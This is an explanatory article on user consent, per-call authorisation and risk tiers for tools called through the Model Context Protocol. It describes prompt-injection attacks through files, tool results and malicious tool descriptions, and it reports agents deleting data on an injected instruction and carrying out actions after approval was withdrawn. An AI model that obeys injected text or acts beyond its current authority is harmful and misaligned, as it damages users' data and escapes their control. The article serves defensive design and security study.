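# Call-time consent, compile-time approval and risk tiers for tools that AI models call

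## How a model calls a tool, and when permission can be asked

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It depends on other software to read a file or send an e-mail, usually through tool calling. A developer describes a set of functions to the model, the model writes a request for one of them, and ordinary code carries out the request. An application that works through a task with a series of such calls is an agent. Because the model chooses the calls, the user often does not know in advance which calls it will make or what they will contain. The user can permit a tool before any call takes place, which is compile-time approval, or permit a particular call just before it runs, which is call-time consent. Many systems also sort tools into risk tiers by how much harm a call could do, so that harmless calls run automatically, while dangerous ones require permission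 or are blocked.

Much of this software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by separate programs. The release post for the current revision (2026-07-28) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world.

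For example, an office assistant might have three tools. `read_file(path)` returns the contents of a file, `send_message(to, body)` sends a message to any address, and `run_command(command)` runs a line of text as a command on the user's computer. A customer has written to ask what an annual licence costs, and the user tells the assistant to answer her using the files in the project folder.

### One call from start to end

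The host is the application the user works in. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. A server is a program that offers tools and carries out the calls. For each server, the host creates a client that connects only to that server. Suppose that the office assistant has one server for files and commands and another for messages. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the context it needs. The message server therefore receives an address and a text but not the user's instruction, so it can't check them against what the user asked for. This is one reason the design makes the host responsible for consent.

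The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition includes a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally states what arguments the tool takes and their types. It can also include annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads. The schema for `send_message` would specify two strings but would not limit the text they contain.

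The host puts these definitions and the user's request in the model's context, the text from which the model works. The model then outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The host can still discard this output without any effect outside the model. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action" and therefore places its check there.

In the example the model would probably ask first for `read_file` with the path of a price list. The file server returns the contents, the host adds them to the context, and the model writes a second call. When the host forwards it, the message server receives roughly this:

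```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_message",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "customer@example.com",
      "body": "The annual licence costs 1,200 euros."
    }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a metadata block that the specification's examples omit for brevity. No field records whether a person approved the call. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server cannot detect whether the host asked anyone.

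The server executes the call and returns a result, or it may reply that it first needs something from the user. It requests this through elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question through the host. The host hands the result to the model, which either writes another call or answers. By now, one sentence from the user has led to two calls, and the user wrote the arguments for neither. The price in the message came from a file, and the address may have too.

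### Two moments for permission

The terms come from programming, where a compiler translates source code into a runnable program at compile time, and the program does its work at run time. A compiler can verify that a function receives a string, but not which string someone will later type. Similarly, a person gives compile-time approval to a tool, a server or a fixed program when it is installed, registered or reviewed. Call-time consent covers a single call and its arguments.

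On the path above, compile-time approval comes at or before the `tools/list` exchange. A person who reviews the office assistant at that stage can see that a tool named `send_message` exists and that it takes an address and a body. The reviewer cannot see the customer's address or the sentence about the price, because the model has not written the call yet. Call-time consent belongs in the short interval after the model writes the call and before the server executes it.

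MCP has a formal example of compile-time approval. Some applications let a user install a local server with one click on a link, which can contain an arbitrary command. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires the client to display the full command, including all its arguments, with a warning, and to run it only if the user actively agrees. The user sees the command that sets up the server, but the dialog cannot show the messages that the server's tools will later send.

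Yao and colleagues describe two points during a tool call when a person can be asked for consent. The host can prompt the user before it forwards the call, or the server can ask the user through the host. Companies sometimes add a gateway between client and server as a further checkpoint, and the 2026 revision makes this easier because the headers of each web request now include the method and the tool's name. A gateway that uses only those headers can identify a call to `send_message`, but not where the message is going. To find the destination, it would have to read the body of the request, unless the server has marked that argument for copying into a header.

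The "Always Allow" button appears at call time, in a dialog about one call, but pressing it also permits calls that the model has not yet written. For those later calls, it resembles approval at installation.

Other writers use different terms for the same division. NHIMG's *What breaks when MCP tool access is only reviewed at install time?* contrasts install-time approval with execution-time controls. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes "tool-level consent toggles", which attach a permission to a tool's name whatever the arguments of a particular call. Its main example, an agent that answers a product inquiry with a file search and an e-mail tool, is close to the office assistant. In *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, registration determines whether the model can see and call a tool, while authorisation determines whether a particular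 invocation may go ahead in the current context. For checks on single calls, *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "per-call" judgement, *Before the Tool Call* (2026) uses "pre-action authorization" and *Tool-Call Safety Is Not Text Safety* uses "action-time authorization".

Most of these terms refer to authorisation, which is broader than consent because only consent requires a person. Authorisation is a decision that a call may proceed, and a written rule or another model can make it. *ToolFence*, for instance, gives each proposed call to a second model, along with the user's request and a record of whether each argument came from the user, a tool's output or the first model itself. Authorisation and consent both differ from authentication, which only establishes who is calling. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent can hold a valid access token and still lack the authority for a specific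 request. They argue for deciding on each action instead of granting broad trust at the start, and they present this as an old principle of computer security, complete mediation, under which a system checks every access at the point of use.

*Before the Tool Call* offers some evidence that a check outside the model matters. Its test environment logged 4,437 authorisation decisions over 1,151 sessions and offered attackers a $5,000 bounty. Attempts to talk the model into a forbidden action succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. A strict enough policy can block every attack by also refusing much legitimate work, so the result is better evidence for where to put the check than for any particular set of rules.

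### The specification's wording on human approval

Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically based on its context and the user's prompts. The protocol's page on tools prescribes no particular form of user interaction, but it warns that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the ability to deny tool calls. It recommends that applications make clear which tools the model has, indicate visibly when one runs, and present confirmation prompts. Its security considerations also recommend that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call to the server, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks.

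The Model Context Protocol specification follows a convention of internet standards in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The words have this force only in capitals. According to the specification's overview, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, so by the overview's own convention it does not formally bind implementers. Li and colleagues nevertheless read the principle as a requirement, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a mandate.

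Delimarsky's rule for one-click installation uses the capitalised MUST. A client with that feature must therefore ask before it installs a local server, but is only advised to ask before that server's tools run, even though there is less to see at installation.

A capitalised MUST for calls would have limited effect, because a protocol governs the messages between programs and a confirmation dialog happens inside the host. The request shown above would look the same whether or not the user had read and approved it. The overview acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves them to implementers. Microsoft made the same complaint in April 2026, when it introduced an open-source toolkit meant to fill the gap, saying that MCP has no built-in checkpoint for the question "is this agent allowed to invoke this tool, with these arguments, at this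 time?"

Yao and colleagues traced the path of an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and found no approval step in the default set-up of 32. Those 32 comprise all 16 of the sample's software kits for building agents and 16 of its 25 finished applications. The kits' makers mostly leave approval to the developer of the finished application. The main sample omits closed-source products, so these shares do not describe the whole market, but they do show that a given host may not do what the specification recommends.

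### Prompt injection

The main reason for a check outside the model is prompt injection, in which the model treats text it reads as an instruction even though the user did not give it. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of files all reach the model as text in one context, with no hard boundary between what the user wants and what a document contains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a document or web page that contains an order to delete files, which the model may follow after reading it. In the office example, anyone who can put a file in the project folder could add a line that directs the assistant to send other documents to an outside address. The `read_file` call that loads the line changes nothing by itself, but the `send_message` call that follows does the harm. Surapani and colleagues class this as a way around authorisation, a variant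 of what security researchers call the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority acts for someone who has none. The resulting call is well formed, names a permitted tool and runs with the user's own access rights.

Instructions to the model reduce the problem but do not remove it. Microsoft tested an agent protected only by safety rules in its prompt. It ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reports that more than one in four of the adversarial scenarios succeeded. This was an internal evaluation, and Microsoft makes a competing remedy, but an independent test supports the same conclusion. Yao and colleagues asked agents to list some notes and delete one of them, an old draft. The read-only tool that listed the notes returned their titles followed by an instruction to delete a second note, which contained tax records. Across four agent kits and several wordings of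 the instruction, one of the five models never deleted the second note, and the other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. All five were low-cost models, so this rate may not hold for the strongest systems. When the server marked its delete tool as destructive but asked no one for confirmation, the models attempted the unwanted deletion 180 times, and every attempt succeeded.

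## Why approving a tool does not authorise each call

The user in Yao and colleagues' test had provided the tool that deleted the tax records, and the tool worked as described. If approval of a tool authorised everything an agent did with it, the user would have authorised that deletion too. The case against that view has four premises:

1. A person who approves a tool approves a set of possible calls, namely every combination of arguments that the tool accepts.
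2. Consent covers only the calls that the approver could foresee and would accept.
3. In a fixed program, the reviewed code limits which calls occur, so a person who approves the code can approve the calls.
4. A language model picks the arguments after the approval, from text that other people may have written.

Approving a tool does not settle whether the approver authorised a particular call. A written rule can still let calls run without asking the approver, but the system has to check each call and its arguments against that rule.

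### How many calls one approval covers

A help desk with 200 tickets might have a tool `set_status(ticket, status)`, where the status is either open or closed. The tool allows 200 × 2 = 400 different calls. A reviewer can judge them all in advance without checking each one, because closing one ticket is much like closing another. If five tickets must stay open because of a legal dispute, the reviewer can exclude the five calls that would close them and approve the other 395.

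The office assistant's `run_command(command)` takes any string. With 95 printable characters, there are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible strings of twenty characters, and commands can be much longer. Most do nothing useful, but the reviewer cannot sort the rest into a few groups and judge each group. Two commands that differ by one character can have very different effects, and the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. The body of `send_message(to, body)` has the same problem, although a developer could restrict the address to a list.

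An approver needs to foresee the kinds of effect a permission allows, but not each call. Someone who approves `set_status` foresees enough by knowing that tickets will close and reopen. Permission dialogs can convey these effects poorly. Adversa AI, a security firm, gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks whether the user trusts a project folder. Pressing Enter can also start an MCP server defined in the project's files. The server runs with all the developer's privileges and needs no tool call from the model. A user who thought the question was about reading and editing files has not meaningfully consented to running that server.

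### Fixed programs and the confused deputy

Ordinary software routinely uses powerful functions without asking anyone. A script might run every Friday and close each ticket whose customer has not replied for 30 days. A reviewer who reads the script can see that it never reopens a ticket and never closes one early. The reviewer does not know which tickets will close next Friday, but can approve the rule that picks them. Even `run_command` is not a problem in a script that always passes it the same backup command, although the tool still accepts other strings.

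This works only as far as the code itself determines the arguments. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives a well-known counterexample, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers had added code to a compiler to record which language features people used. To let it save these statistics, they gave it a licence to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

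Nobody had tampered with the compiler. Hardy maintains that its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user who started it and the licence, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. In this case, it used the licence's permission on a file the user had named.

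Tymshare first let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and permits a program to write to it. Each user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

So approving fixed code also approves its calls if the code hard-codes or checks the arguments that matter. An agent is in the same position as the compiler for nearly every argument, because its access rights come from the user but the argument may come from text written by a stranger.

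### Complete mediation in current agents

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) connects the confused deputy to complete mediation, the principle of checking every access, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check is suspect, because the authority may have changed since. A tool approval that covers all later calls is such a shortcut. It is also weak because the earlier check covered the tool, not the object that the call affects.

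Common agent software omits the call-time check by default. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes "capability gating", which controls what tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation. (These capabilities are just available tools, and have little to do with Hardy's.) The study examined the public source code of the agent frameworks LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them restrict the tools, but none, by default, checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses calls that do not comply. LangChain, for example, looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. The Stripe toolkit can restrict the available actions and the access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks,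 and Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as design defaults, not vulnerabilities.

In a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that would change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change because the account number had the right form. A gate that compared the number with the operator's list of verified accounts refused the same call. The list has to come from outside the model, because text that can alter the account in the call could otherwise alter the list too. In further tests, the gate refused 48 prepared attempts to get round it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was told the reason for each refusal. It also allowed ten legitimate calls, but that is too few to show how much ordinary work it would block, and Mellafe Zuvic built both the gate and the tests.

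Some models propose unauthorised calls much more often than others. In a sweep of 27 models by the same author, the twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. At least one flagship model made no such attempts. Using a stronger model therefore reduces the number of unauthorised calls, but the user's approval of the tool does not cover those that remain.

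Complete mediation also matters when an approval ends during a task. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran agents through 18 office and software tasks, each with two variants in which, for instance, the owner withdrew approval or a fact it depended on changed after the agent had begun. The agents' instructions permitted an action only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. The agents' ordinary tools could have revealed the change in only 14 of the 36 runs, and in those GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. With timely notice, the totals fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Sonnet.

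A successful result does not show that every call was authorised. Santos-Grueiro also used three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark, τ-bench, and withdrew approval just before the first change to the customer's data. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change in every run. The benchmark's scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

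### Tools narrow enough to approve outright

If a reviewer can approve every call to `set_status`, developers could try to build all tools that way. They could replace the office assistant's `send_message` with `send_price(customer, product)`, where ordinary code looks up the price and writes the sentence. With 50 customers and 12 products, there are 600 possible calls, and a reviewer might well accept them all. A line in the project folder that asks for confidential documents would then fail, because no call can send them. This reply is sound for such tools and consistent with the argument, because approving a tool does approve its calls when the approver can foresee and would accept every one.

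Yet a call that is acceptable in general can be wrong at the time it is made. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, someone approves a change to the status of ticket 42 when the ticket is at version 7. If the customer then adds a complaint and the ticket moves to version 8, the approval is based on facts that are out of date. An agent might also apply the approval for ticket 42 to ticket 99. The tool allows all these calls, and it also allows 200 calls in a row that close every ticket on the desk. Tools that are harmless individually can also do harm when used together.

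Restricting the type of an argument does not establish who had the right to choose its value. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives the example of a log from an automated software build. The agent can properly take the name of the failed file from the log, but the log should not determine which tool the agent uses or fill in a field that marks a change as approved. In the proposed design, trusted code validates each value taken from untrusted text and releases it for one field only. This suits short, well-defined values such as a file path, a time interval or a choice from a list.

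Shell commands, database queries and changes to source code are harder to control because their text determines their effect, so the design requires authorisation of the exact effect. On a benchmark of 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised effects, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The check is only one possible reason why the other 169 episodes did not end in a safe completion. The result suggests that agents can do a good deal of useful work under strict control of free text. Narrow tools alone could not have achieved this, since a coding agent has to write code.

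### Plans approved before the model reads anything

Another way to recover the advantages of a fixed program is to have the model write one. The model receives only the user's request and produces a complete plan, which the user can approve before the agent opens any file. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler because it translates a request into operations that should preserve the request's meaning. One of the defences they review, CaMeL, derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's query, so text the agent reads later cannot change it. CaMeL also tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

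For the customer's question about the annual licence, the plan would be to read the price list, extract the price and send it to the customer. An instruction in the price list to send other files would have no effect, because no step sends them. Approving this plan is therefore close to approving a reviewed script. The plan contains the customer's address if the user typed it. If the address is to be taken from the customer's letter, the plan specifies only that it will come from there, and a separate rule has to determine whether that is good enough.

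Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but they find that it leaves the model's judgement exposed. They define the missing property with a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material that the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let *δ* be an insertion that should make no difference to the correct answer, such as self-praise in a paper under review. Then for every such *δ*,

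*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ *δ* is the material with the insertion. Suppose a user approves a plan to read three suppliers' quotations and send an order to the best one. Flattering text in one quotation could win that supplier the order. The agent would carry out exactly the approved steps, and the user foresaw all three possible recipients, but the supplier would have influenced the choice among them.

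CaMeL also assumes that tools work as described. Qu and colleagues reject this assumption for agents that install add-ons from open marketplaces. They cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons on one marketplace, and an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 add-ons.

Some requests cannot be fully planned in advance. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the customer's letter requests, the steps depend on the letter. The plan can include an open step, which brings back the original problem, or the assistant can stop after reading the letter and ask the user to approve the rest.

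### Broad permission as delegation

A defender of broad permissions can argue that users need not foresee each action to authorise it. A manager who asks an assistant to deal with the post has not foreseen each letter, but the assistant's replies still carry the manager's authority. If a user knowingly gives an agent the same latitude, it seems patronising to insist that the user did not really consent. Qu and colleagues accept a limited version of this argument. Under their definition, a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from an outside source has authorised the actions the recipe calls for, within the scope of that delegation.

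Delegation justifies many calls that the user could not have listed, so requiring the user to foresee more than the kinds of effect and their limits would be too strict. But delegation gives authority to a particular delegate. A manager who delegates to an assistant relies on the assistant's judgement, and has not authorised a payment just because a stranger's note in the post asked for it. An agent's call looks the same whether the model chose the arguments on the user's behalf or copied them from such a note. The permission alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a check has to consider the arguments and, where possible, their origin.

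A delegation also needs limits that software can apply. Santos-Grueiro accepts that an "Allow Always" rule can authorise later calls if it records a scope covering the operation's full input and the system derives permission for each exact effect from that scope. Permission to close any ticket in the returns queue would qualify, because it covers both arguments of `set_status`. A rule that records only the name `run_command` would not, because it leaves the command unspecified. A rule permitting any command would probably meet the formal conditions, but whether it authorised each call would depend on whether the user understood what it included.

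Other designs impose similar limits. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) replaces an informal statement that someone approved an action with an authorisation object whose scope a program can check independently. Under *Agent libOS* (2026), a program may narrow the authority it passes on but may not widen it.

In existing products, a saved approval can apply more widely than the user intended. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traces an example in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stores the opening part of the approved command as a rule, but not the task, the project or the justification. A later session in a different project loads the rule and runs a matching command without asking, even if the user meant to approve it for the first project only.

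### Tools that change after approval

Even a well-understood approval can become outdated if the tool's description or the program that carries out its calls changes. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a "rug pull", in which a server obtains approval with a harmless tool description and later replaces it with one that contains instructions to the model. The user may never see the new text, because many hosts show only a simplified description while the model reads the full one.

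The effect can extend beyond the server's own tools. Invariant Labs connected Cursor, a coding application, to a trusted e-mail server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to send every e-mail to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The trusted e-mail tool had not changed. The malicious description was there from the start, but a server could also introduce one after approval. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, looked for a publicly named victim of such a change in production and had found none by April 2026.

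The command that starts a server on the user's own computer can also change. The host usually reads this command from a configuration file. If the host ties the user's approval to the server's entry in that file and does not check the command again, anyone who can edit the file can substitute another program. Cursor had this flaw and fixed it.

Santos-Grueiro includes the Cursor case in a collection of 17 corrected flaws in three products. In each, the approval did not cover what the product executed. In five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, an agent that works directly on the user's computer, ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it, and ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the product executed something the user had not approved, such as arguments the dialog did not show. Thirteen of the 17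 flaws are in OpenClaw, so the collection shows that these failures occur in real products but not how common they are.

Approving a whole folder covers even more. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a malicious pull request, a change that an outsider proposes to a project, can execute code through Claude Code. In its scenario, the maintainer of an open-source project starts Claude Code and is first asked whether to trust the folder. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, trust in a folder extends to every future change in it in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Mindgard, also a security firm, reports that the vendors confirm this is intended. By Mindgard's account, Anthropic regards the later changes as part of what the user agreed to trust.

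This position is reasonable for a folder that only its owner edits. Developers routinely run scripts from projects they trust, and a warning after every edit would be useless. In a shared project, though, other people make later changes, and someone who trusted last month's files may never have seen today's. The vendors' corrections also show that they limit such approvals. Cursor treated the edited server command as a flaw. Anthropic corrected a case in which trust in one folder let another folder's hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) run. It also corrected a case in which a user approved a fixed version of a plugin, but Claude Code ran the latest state of a branch with the same name. Anthropic thus accepts that trust in one folder does not extend to another, but it does not accept that trust lapses when the folder's contents change.

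### Pinning and re-approval

To deal with definitions that change after approval, Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which ties an approval to one version of a server and its tools. The host can do this with a hash, a short value computed from a text that almost certainly changes if the text does. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash over its name, description, input schema and annotations, and stores it with the approval. For a local server, the hash should also cover the command, its arguments and the environment settings. The host later computes the hash again from the current definition. If the value differs, the host suspends the approval, shows the user what has changed and asks again.

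A comparison made when the application starts does not catch a definition that changes an hour later, so *Agent libOS* repeats the comparison immediately before dispatching each call.

A hash detects changes only in the text that goes into it. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex users review the exact definition of a hook but not the contents of the file it refers to, so someone can rewrite that file without changing the definition or any hash of it. In the same tests, a local MCP server got no separate review and started before the first prompt once the user had trusted the project. A host can also hash the referenced file, but that file may load others, which the host would have to find and hash too.

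For a remote server the host cannot do this, because the program runs on someone else's computer. The operator can change what a tool does without changing its description. PolicyLayer describes a proposal for signed tool definitions with fixed versions. A signature would let the host verify who issued a definition, but not what the program behind it does.

Re-approval also takes the user's time. Developers of legitimate servers change tool descriptions when they correct a spelling mistake or add an argument, and under strict pinning the user must approve each change. The host can make this easier by showing only what changed. Once the user agrees, the approval covers the new version of the tool. Pinning ensures that `run_command` is still the tool the user reviewed, but it doesn't restrict which commands the tool accepts.

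## Risk tiers: read-only, mutating and high

A host can check every call, but it cannot sensibly ask a person about each one. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source framework for personal agents, argues that asking each time would make an agent unusable. The host therefore needs a rule for sorting calls into tiers.

The tier of a call depends on its effect (whether it changes anything), its reversibility (whether the organisation can restore the earlier state by its own means) and its reach (whether anything goes to people or systems outside). A reviewer can apply these tests in order:

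1. A call is high if it is hard to undo, reaches outsiders, moves money or runs arbitrary commands.
2. If none of this applies but the call changes something, it is mutating.
3. If the call only returns data and changes nothing, it is read-only.

The order matters because some calls fit more than one tier's description. For example, a request to a stranger's website changes nothing on the user's computer, but it belongs in the high tier because it reaches an outsider.

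### Classifying the example tools

The office assistant's `read_file(path)` is read-only because it returns a file's contents without changing the file. `send_message(to, body)` is in the high tier, although it deletes nothing, because it can send to any address and the user cannot take back a message once the recipient has read it.

The help desk's `set_status(ticket, status)` is mutating, because someone can reopen a ticket that the agent closed by mistake. It would be high if the software e-mailed the customer whenever a ticket closed. The reviewer therefore has to know what a tool sets off in other systems.

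`run_command(command)` has no single effect. One command lists the files in a folder, another creates an empty file, and others copy files to a different computer or erase them. Let *A*(*t*) be the set of arguments that a tool *t* accepts, and order the tiers read-only < mutating < high. A reviewer who has to give the whole tool one tier should use the maximum:

tier(*t*) = max { tier(*t*, *a*) : *a* ∈ *A*(*t*) }.

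An average would be misleading, because even if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, an attacker will aim for the hundredth.

The organisation can lower the maximum by limiting what commands can do. If `run_command` works on a disposable copy of the files, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without network access, no command can reach an outsider or damage the originals. A host could then reasonably treat the tool as mutating until someone copies the results back.

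Reversibility also depends on the organisation. Deleting a file is mutating where the system keeps old versions and high where it does not. The host or organisation therefore has to set the tiers as a matter of policy. A policy can also classify tools by origin, as Zhu and colleagues do. Tools that come with SemaClaw run without asking for consent, while file operations, outbound requests and MCP servers that the user installs need consent for each call by default. They justify this by saying that the bundled tools cannot affect outside systems, yet the bundled servers include one for outbound message delivery. If that server can send messages to anyone except the user, it would be high under a classification by effect.

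### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach annotations to a tool but defines no risk tiers. Its schema defines four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. Each is true or false and has a default that applies when the server omits it.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment. | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes. If false, it only adds things. | true |
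| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open set of external entities, as a web search does. | true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false. A client that applies the worst-case defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that changes its environment, may do so destructively, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems.

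A cautious host could turn the hints into tiers as follows:

- If `readOnlyHint` is true and `openWorldHint` is false, the tool is read-only.
- If `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` are all false, the tool is mutating.
- Every other combination is high, with the defaults standing in for missing hints.

Existing products use looser rules. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a mapping to read, write and destructive calls that omits `openWorldHint`. It treats a tool without `readOnlyHint` as a write, which is milder than the protocol's assumption that an unannotated tool may be destructive. According to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), Codex always requires approval when `destructiveHint` is true, even if `readOnlyHint` is also true. The schema gives `destructiveHint` no meaning for a read-only tool, so Codex handles the contradiction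 cautiously.

Even accurate hints do not always produce the right tier. The table below applies the cautious mapping to the example tools and to a tool that can pay only suppliers on a fixed list.

| Tool | Accurate hints | Tier from the hints | Tier by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | read-only, closed | read-only | read-only |
| `set_status` | changes things, destructive, closed | high | mutating |
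| `send_message` | changes things, only adds, open | high | high |
| `run_command` | changes things, destructive, open | high | high |
| `pay_supplier` | changes things, only adds, closed | mutating | high |

The mapping rates `set_status` too high because the tool overwrites the old status and so isn't purely additive, even though anyone can set the status back. The error over `pay_supplier` is more serious because that tool moves money. Its author could still defend every hint, since a payment adds an entry to the accounts and the list of suppliers is closed. MCP's hints separate destructive changes from additive ones, not permanent changes from reversible ones. Some developers may not notice the difference. PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module*, part of an agent framework's documentation, explains `destructiveHint` as "destructive/irreversible effects", which would make `send_message`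 destructive too. A reviewer should therefore treat the hints as a first draft of the tiers and correct it.

The mapping does not use `idempotentHint` because that hint concerns repeated calls. A host can use it to decide whether to retry a failed call, and the July 2026 revision has made repeated calls more common. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client now answers an elicitation by resending the original call with the user's reply. A client that uses the protocol's web transport must also send a new request if the connection breaks before the result arrives. By then the message server may already have sent the e-mail, so the customer could receive it twice after one approval. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes the NSA's May 2026 guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

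### The dispute over hints from untrusted servers

The server supplies the hints, but the user may need protection from that same server. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, recounts how reviewers of the original proposal argued over this problem. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

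The contributors compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints by default. A client that has grounds to trust a particular server may rely on its hints more heavily. The current specification says that clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The schema adds that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers, but the lower-case "should" is not binding.

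The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. A tool without hints belongs in the highest tier, so a hint can only leave it there or move it down. The operator of a malicious server gains by moving tools down, for example by declaring `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files. A host that applies the defaults therefore loses some convenience but no safety by ignoring an untrusted server's hints.

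For servers that an organisation runs itself or has inspected, the compromise is more useful. A blog post by the vendor Stacklok, *tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, recommends a curated registry that compares each tool's annotations with its source code, so that a policy can rely on them. The public MCP registry cannot currently do this. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the registry's 72,606 version records, which cover 21,643 servers, and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format does not include them. To see the annotations, a reviewer has to connect to the server or read its code.

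Hungerford and colleagues observe that most clients usually treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinction. A false hint can then take effect as soon as the user installs the server, so the approval at installation matters even more.

### How many tools have annotations

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 of the registry's active servers that run on the user's computer and come from npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software. Of these, 195 started and answered. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Servers seem to annotate either all of their tools or none, since 72 annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and Afsar found no server that annotated only some.

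In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, Afsar found that 41.5% of tools had no annotations, a smaller share than in the random sample, so a study of such servers would overstate how far a host can rely on hints. However, the random sample leaves out servers that run only remotely, which made up about half of the registry in August 2026. Afsar also recorded only whether hints existed, not whether they were accurate.

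Under the cautious mapping, at least 58.8% of these tools would be rated high regardless of what they do. A host that strictly followed the protocol's defaults would ask the user about many harmless calls, which may be why some products relax those defaults. Until recently, MCP's own example code gave developers few annotations to copy. The "Everything" example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) supplied them for all 18. The project accepted the change in May.

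### Proposals for richer annotations

The four hints cannot indicate that data is secret, a call costs money or an action is reversible. In March 2026, Hungerford and colleagues counted five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. One, from contributors at GitHub and OpenAI, would describe trust and sensitivity, in response to gaps the two companies found when running MCP in production.

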